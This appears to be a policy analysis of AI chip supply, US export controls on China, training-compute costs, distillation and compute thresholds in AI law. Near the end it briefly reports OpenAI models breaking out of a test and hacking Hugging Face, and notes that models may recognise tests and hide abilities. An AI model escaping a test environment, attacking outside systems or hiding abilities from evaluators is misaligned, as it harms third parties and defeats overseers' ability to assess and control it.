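A lab with strong engineers can make different chips more nearly interchangeable by building its own layer of software between its models and the hardware. It can then send each job to whichever chip is cheapest. AI systems that write code should further lower the cost of supporting another chip. They are fairly well suited to rewriting kernels, because a program can check whether the new version gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. In METR's experiment, which involved similar work, participants with a newer Claude model sped up a training script much sooner. In the earlier example, halving the cost of supporting another chip means that switching pays at $500 million of yearly spending on computing instead of $1 billion. Many more companies could then afford to leave CUDA.

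However, software can also deepen the dependence. Much of a lab's efficiency comes from fitting its programs closely to one chip. Engineers have to rework FlashAttention, for example, for hardware with a different memory layout. Each such improvement for Nvidia's chips makes a rival's chip less attractive to the lab by comparison, until someone repeats the work for that chip.

Better software also changes what a chip is worth. Suppose a megawatt of chips earns a lab $50 million a year, and a software improvement doubles the number of tokens those chips can produce. If competition cuts the price of a token by a third, the same chips earn $67 million, and the lab will pay more for additional ones. If the price falls by more than half, they earn less than before. The first case fits 2026 better, because demand was strong enough to push up chip rents while software was improving quickly. In that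 case, Nvidia can charge more even if the lab needs fewer chips for each task.

Of these effects, interchangeability probably matters most for Nvidia's profits over the next few years, because the company's margin is high enough to reward anyone who overcomes the switching costs. It would have a much smaller effect on the total supply of computing power, because TPUs also need TSMC's wafers and the same scarce memory as Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this view. It believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals, and its software already ran on three kinds of chip, yet it still had to pay high prices to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

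## Using China's restricted chip supply as a test

Anthropic could get more chips in 2026 by paying more for them. Chinese labs often can't, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has many strong AI researchers and several companies rich enough to compete, and the restrictions reduce its supply of chips but mostly leave its software research alone. That makes it the nearest thing to an experiment on whether chips or software limit progress. The best Chinese models should keep up with American ones if software can replace chips, and fall further behind if it can't.

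Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Supporters and critics of US chip export controls can both cite this result. Which side is right depends on how scarce chips were in China and how much Chinese labs gained from having American labs ahead of them.

### What the United States has restricted

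The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rules covered chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower links. In October 2023, as Mondaq explains, BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. That ended lawful sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but more memory, so it is much better at serving models than you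 would expect from its peak speed. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and added limits on high-bandwidth memory.

Policy then changed direction several times in a year. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide export rule that Nvidia opposed, came out in January 2025 and covered the weights of some closed models as well as chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May. It had stopped H20 sales in April, and it allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, according to Baker McKenzie, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200 if the US government received 25%.

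BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen remote users. Independent testers in the United States must also check the chips (BIS, 2026).

In November, BIS (2026) issued a further rule against Chinese companies using chips remotely in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil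 and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework.

| How a Chinese company might get computing power | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Import H200s or similar chips | Licence, with BIS deciding case by case |
| Import Blackwell or newer chips | Effectively barred |
| Buy chips through a subsidiary abroad | Licence, required since 2023 |
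| Rent chips in another country | Licence for the supplier above 12 million TPP |
| Have chips made in China | Limits on equipment and high-bandwidth memory |

BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied to the third of these routes, according to Quartz (2026), so companies had evidently been unsure whether it did.

### China's own limits on imports

By late 2026, the Chinese government was blocking more H200 chips than the US government was. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Chinese officials withheld permission for large imports because they wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

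According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would nearly match xAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

The figure of 600,000 stockpiled chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. At $30,000 each, that is only 80,000 chips. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that a US official had told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached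 China or Hong Kong. Either the stockpile is much smaller than 600,000 or it consists mostly of chips that Nvidia did not count as licensed sales to China.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a lab doing a great deal with few chips. DeepSeek's technical report gives enough detail to work out the training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the total is

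6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's own estimate is 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth of what it estimates for the original GPT-4.

Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. Dividing the total FLOP by the chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, which is about 35% of the H800's peak for 16-bit numbers, or 17% of its peak for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. These are ordinary rates, so DeepSeek saved compute mainly by using a model that needed fewer operations. But its engineers had to work around the H800's slow links between chips, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication.

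Two short later stages bring the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek priced these at $2 each, which gives the widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million. According to the technical report, this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the chips themselves, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each.

The final-run shares that Denain and Wu calculated give a rough idea of the missing research. V3's development would have had a compute budget of about $25 million if the final run took 22.6% of it, as at MiniMax, or about $58 million if it took 9.6%, as at OpenAI. Even the higher figure is about 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, but it excludes the other models DeepSeek was developing.

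V3 was less of a break from the trend than many people thought. An updated version from March 2025 scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 125.8 for the March 2023 GPT-4. Merely matching GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute after two years would imply software progress of about 2.5× a year. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, so the true rate was higher, but it could easily be the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole industry.

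DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought chips were still necessary despite advances in software. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, he said that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. By his account, Chinese labs were behind in software as well as in chips.

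### How much compute each side has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. This ratio is approximate because the dataset covers only a small part of the world's total. The difference between individual labs can be larger. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined.

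That ratio overstates the effect of the controls, because the two companies are small and would probably have spent far less than Anthropic even without them. China's biggest technology companies are a better test. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a total list price above $35 billion. They had the money for better chips but couldn't get enough of them.

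Prices are further evidence that Chinese labs are short of chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $900,000, or well over $100,000 per chip including its share of the server, while the chip alone costs perhaps $30,000 elsewhere. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. A lab that pays these prices must expect an extra chip to be very useful. However, part of the premium is due to Beijing's import limits and would remain if the United States dropped its controls.

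Chinese developers have been fairly open about the shortage. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while Qwen's team used most of its compute to serve customers. Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting a weakness in its own product.

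### How far Huawei's chips fill the gap

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but it supplied only about 3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, and it charged higher prices than Nvidia.

The main limit on China's chip supply is manufacturing. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, and Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. They can still make fairly good chips with older machines, but with more steps and more waste. High-bandwidth memory is a second constraint, since the three companies that dominate its production are South Korean and American.

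Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as many operations per second as the Nvidia rack but used about four times the power. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power matters less than it would in many countries, and less than the need for over five times as many chips per system.

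Huawei's chips are also better established in inference than in training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on them, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. Chinese officials seem to accept this division of labour. They reportedly told companies in 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. That policy makes sense for a country short of good training chips, and it gives Huawei customers while the company improves its chips.

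### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Estimates of China's AI gap with the US varied widely in 2026. In April, Stanford University's AI Index declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3%. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

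Percentages are a poor measure here because they depend on how hard the tests are. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its results show how much the choice matters:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
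| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the two well-known public tests at the top, V4 is nearly level. It is far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. CAISI combined its tests with a method much like the Rosetta Stone equation and concluded that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's. It placed V4 close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose put the lag at about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable, even though CAISI works for one side in this competition, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its set-up.

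Something similar happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best US models in hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so 20 times on average.

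Other estimates of the lag are closer to four months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026, many of them Chinese. It likened the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released about eight months apart, so some of the disagreement between four and eight months comes from how the lag is counted. The credible estimates range from four to nine months. All of them are based on released models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had better ones in-house by November.

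### How a lab with few chips catches up

Epoch AI considers three ways for a lab to compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. The lab can invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models.

A shortage of chips may encourage invention by giving labs more reason to try risky ways of saving compute. DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it answers is a good example. But labs with more chips can test more ideas, and they also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. DeepSeek's richer rivals can also use any method it publishes in a bigger training run.

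Labs can copy a method faster than they can invent one. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that reasoning training worked, and several labs had their own versions within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But a lab that copies a method still has to do a new training run, which takes perhaps three months, and the leaders advance in that time. Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold difference in compute.

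### Why distillation makes following cheaper

The third way, distillation, favours followers more clearly. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token:

student's loss = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

The sum covers all possible tokens, so the student learns which token the teacher rated most probable and which others came close. A company that pays to use a rival's model usually sees only the text, so it trains its own model on that instead. People now call this distillation too.

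The saving is largest in reasoning. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes on attempts that fail, whereas a student can start from the teacher's successful solutions. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI estimates that this can work with about 4 billion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that text takes

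6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

or about a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. The student scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on GPQA-Diamond where R1 scored 72%.

That comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the student had already been pretrained. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining this version took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3 needed. Distillation replaced the search for good reasoning, but the student still needed the general knowledge from pretraining. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on GPQA-Diamond.

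Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed across a wide range of tasks severalfold, but less than tenfold. It admits that its evidence is thin. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which would fit the pattern in CAISI's results.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as the Qwen example needed. The US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3, and The Decoder thinks K3's poor hacking results support it. That evidence is weak, because K3 could also have done badly if Moonshot had put little effort into that skill.

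If American labs blocked such use completely, or kept their best models to themselves, Chinese labs would need more chips to stay as close behind as they are now. They would also have to do more of their own reinforcement learning, which they already need for skills that are hard to learn from a teacher model's text.

### The case that the controls failed

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that users rated K3 above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for website coding. It also reported that K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in general text while costing 40% less. These results came almost four years after the first chip controls. One interpretation is that the controls pushed Chinese labs towards efficient methods, which made up for the missing chips.

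Epoch AI's data on individual models lend this some support:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No estimate | 134.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

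DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Mistral, a French company free to buy any chip it could afford, released a weaker model four months after R1. Access to chips is not enough to put a lab at the frontier.

But Grok 3 is a poor standard, because xAI used its compute unusually inefficiently. Kimi K2 Thinking used a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, but it came out three months later and still scored five points lower. Moonshot could also already see from GPT-5 what was possible, and may have trained on American models' answers.

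### The case that the controls worked

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. Those who think the export controls worked say that Chinese labs would have led at least some of the time with unrestricted access to chips. They also say the shortage is clearest when labs try to serve their models to customers. In February 2025, shortly after R1 became famous, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access to its models because it lacked server capacity. A lab that can't serve its customers also loses revenue it would have spent on research.

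Larger models make this harder. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even stored at half a byte each, they need 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,128 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s has over 20,000 gigabytes. Chinese labs can split a model across several servers, but the slower links between servers reduce the number of users each chip can serve.

Open weights weaken this argument. Once a Chinese lab publishes a model, cloud companies elsewhere can run it on the best Nvidia chips, as CAISI did with V4. The controls therefore limit Chinese labs' revenue more than the use of their models.

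### What a lag of eight months implies

The two readings are easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose Chinese and American labs have equally good software on any given date and differ only in compute. The Chinese lab then lags by the time the frontier took to grow by that difference:

lag in years = log(ratio of training compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

As in the earlier example of a chip shortage, effective compute in the table grows 24× a year when training compute grows 4×, and 12× when training compute only doubles.

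| American advantage in training compute | Lag at 24× a year | Lag at 12× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10× | 9 months | 11 months |
| 20× | 11 months | 14 months |

A tenfold disadvantage in compute therefore puts a lab less than a year behind, even if its software is no better than its rivals'. The measured gap of four to nine months is about what one would expect from labs with a fifth to a tenth of the compute and roughly equal software. Chinese labs may instead have somewhat worse software of their own and make up the difference by distillation. Either way, a small gap in time doesn't show that chips are unimportant.

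The lag also responds slowly to tighter controls. If American training compute grows 4× a year and Chinese compute only 2×, the ratio between them doubles every year, but the lag grows by less than three months a year. Estimates of the lag differ by more than that, so nobody could be sure of the change for a year or two.

### Leaks and delays

China was never as short of chips as one might expect from the export controls. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang ran before founding DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until late 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the slower H20s. V3 and R1 are therefore evidence of what a good lab can do with a modest stock of nearly first-rate chips, rather than without them.

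The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought another 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate of 140,000 is nearly 70 times the number of chips that trained V3. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are still examining whether officials mishandled the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company.

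Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule will take time to change that. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The threshold also leaves room for some training. At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s can do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, enough for two runs the size of V3. That is far too little to match Anthropic's research, but it shows how hard it would be to stop a single efficient training run by controlling chips.

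These leaks make the controls look less effective than a real chip shortage would be. Beijing's import limits make them look more effective, because they add to a shortage that people may blame entirely on Washington. Chinese labs also had American models to learn from throughout. A chip limit that applied to every lab would leave no leader to copy, so it would probably slow progress at the frontier more than the export controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up.

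## Setting rules by the size of a training run

Export controls restrict who can get chips. A compute threshold lets developers use as many chips as they like, but imposes duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer adds up the operations in its training run, and if the total exceeds the threshold, it must take steps such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

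The measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that this is useful because more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. A threshold also exempts companies that train only small models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

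### Thresholds in force and in draft

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials can't test every model and need some way to decide which ones to examine.

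California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The scope of such laws is still open to debate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

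The US government has no general threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^26 FLOP and another for data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. Its sponsors took it from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would give developers duties that vary with their size, including independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

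| Rule | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Tiers by size of developer | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would revise the draft |
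| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |

### How software progress erodes a threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. If software efficiency grows by a factor a each year, the compute needed after t years is

10^26 / a^t

The table shows this calculation for three rates of software progress. The costs are again based on 30% utilisation and $2 an hour for each chip.

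| Software progress per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Cost of the run after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $21 million | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5 million | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | $2 million | 12 months |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls 6× a year, then in about 15 months a capability that now requires a run at California's threshold would require only a run at the EU's much lower threshold.

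The threshold could weaken faster than this, since Scher's median estimate was that the compute needed to catch up falls by a factor of 16 each year, and distillation can reduce it further. But developers who stay below the threshold will benefit less from the scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Training runs also keep growing, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover routine products from large companies while missing an efficient model that can do what only frontier models could do two years earlier.

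Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that thresholds as governments had designed them were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. This criticism is fair for a fixed threshold meant to keep most developers from obtaining a known capability, but it is less convincing for a threshold that only has to identify the companies that will reach new capabilities first.

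### Who benefits from better software

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown drew a similar distinction between two effects of better software in their 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more developers afford to reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher capability with the compute it already has.

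For example, suppose a small lab can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP and a large lab can afford one of 10^27. If software becomes six times as efficient, the small lab can get results that used to take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the large lab can get results that used to take 6 × 10^27. The small lab gains capabilities it couldn't afford before, but the large lab still has a hundred times as much effective compute. If neither buys more chips and software keeps improving at 6× a year, the small lab needs about two and a half years to reach what the large lab can do now.

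Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the largest investors in compute will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Governments can watch those few companies and prepare defences before others catch up.

This is the best argument for keeping some kind of compute threshold, but it concerns a company's total compute more than the size of any one run. Companies with more compute used to do larger runs, but Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this is no longer always true. A rule based on run size could therefore miss the kind of company that Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted governments to watch.

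### Anthropic's proposal to lower the line

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers, according to IT之家. If software progress runs at 6× a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of it, and by December 2026 just over 14 months had passed since California's governor signed SB 53. The proposal would therefore roughly restore the threshold's original strictness, but lawmakers would have to make another tenfold cut by early 2028 to maintain it.

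McCandlish argued on 4 December that a rule based only on compute misses some capable models. He wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. His example was an attack on Hugging Face, which he said had escaped regulation because of the 10^26 compute threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it.

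The example may not support the argument. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold could well be the harm an incident must cause before a developer has to report it. If so, a lower FLOP threshold would have made no difference.

Anthropic also used 10^25 FLOP as a threshold in a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would cover many models but give the government little power over them. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological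 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but objected that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A run of that size costs about $19 million at the prices above, which a well-funded startup can afford. Sacks has a point about the threshold by itself, but a revenue test like California's would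 exempt most startups wherever the threshold was set.

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, had already argued publicly in June over whether thresholds protect small developers. The answer depends largely on how the threshold changes over time. A fixed threshold protects them less each year, because chips get cheaper and small companies can afford larger runs. A threshold that falls to keep up with software progress protects them even less. If it fell 6× a year, it would reach a $5 million run within two years. A threshold that rises with the largest runs protects small developers well, but it also lets them build models as capable as today's best without any regulatory duties.

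### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Its preamble includes generating synthetic data and fine-tuning among the activities to count, so regulators could probably cover reasoning models without stretching that phrase as far as Caputo thought they would have to.

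Reinforcement learning is still awkward to count, because most of the work is the model attempting tasks, and developers may not think of that as training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on one takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on a tenth of them:

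- generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- training on the selected attempts takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This stage alone puts the model over the EU's threshold if the developer counts the attempts, but not if it counts only the training. A law needs to specify which method to use, or two honest developers could report very different totals for the same work.

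Distillation is harder to deal with. If the law doesn't count the teacher model's compute, a developer can train one very large model, keep it private and release student models that fall below the threshold. But if the law does count it, tiny projects face rules written for frontier labs. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, for example, needed only about 8 × 10^20 FLOP of extra training, which would cost roughly $1,500. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 offered a sensible compromise by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

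The training total should not include the compute a model uses to answer customers. Counting that compute would mostly measure popularity, since a weak model with many users can use more than a powerful one with few. If it is left out, a strong reasoning model may have a low total, so regulators could require developers to test each model with the largest amount of reasoning they offer to customers.

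### Alternatives to a fixed line

| Rule | What it measures | Who can verify it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling threshold | Training FLOP, against a line that drops every year | Auditors with access to training records | Rely on distillation or longer reasoning |
| Capability test | What the finished model can do | Independent testers with full access to the model | Tune the model to known tests, or hide some of its abilities |
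| Spending level | A company's yearly spending on AI development | Financial auditors | Split the company, or record research as customer service |
| Limit on loss | How well the pretrained model predicts text | A third party with a secret test text | Raise the loss on purpose, or rely on post-training |

A falling threshold would need the smallest change to existing laws, but nobody knows how fast it should fall. Epoch AI's interval for software progress is 2× to 50× a year, so a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP should be between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^22 after two years. At the lower end, it would cover runs that cost about $75,000. Kumar and Manning also considered a rising threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run to date. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could manage. But it would require labs to disclose their largest runs, and it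 would do nothing about older capabilities as they spread.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Governor Gavin Newsom raised the idea in 2024, when he questioned whether regulation should depend on computations at all or on a system's actual risks. However, a finished model can be tested only after training, when someone could already steal or misuse it. The result also depends on whether the model shows its full abilities, and Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects newer models to recognise tests more often. The testers' independence matters too. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a lab could still choose an evaluator it expected to be lenient. Officials would also need a way to decide which models to test,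 and a FLOP threshold is easy to apply and good enough for that purpose.

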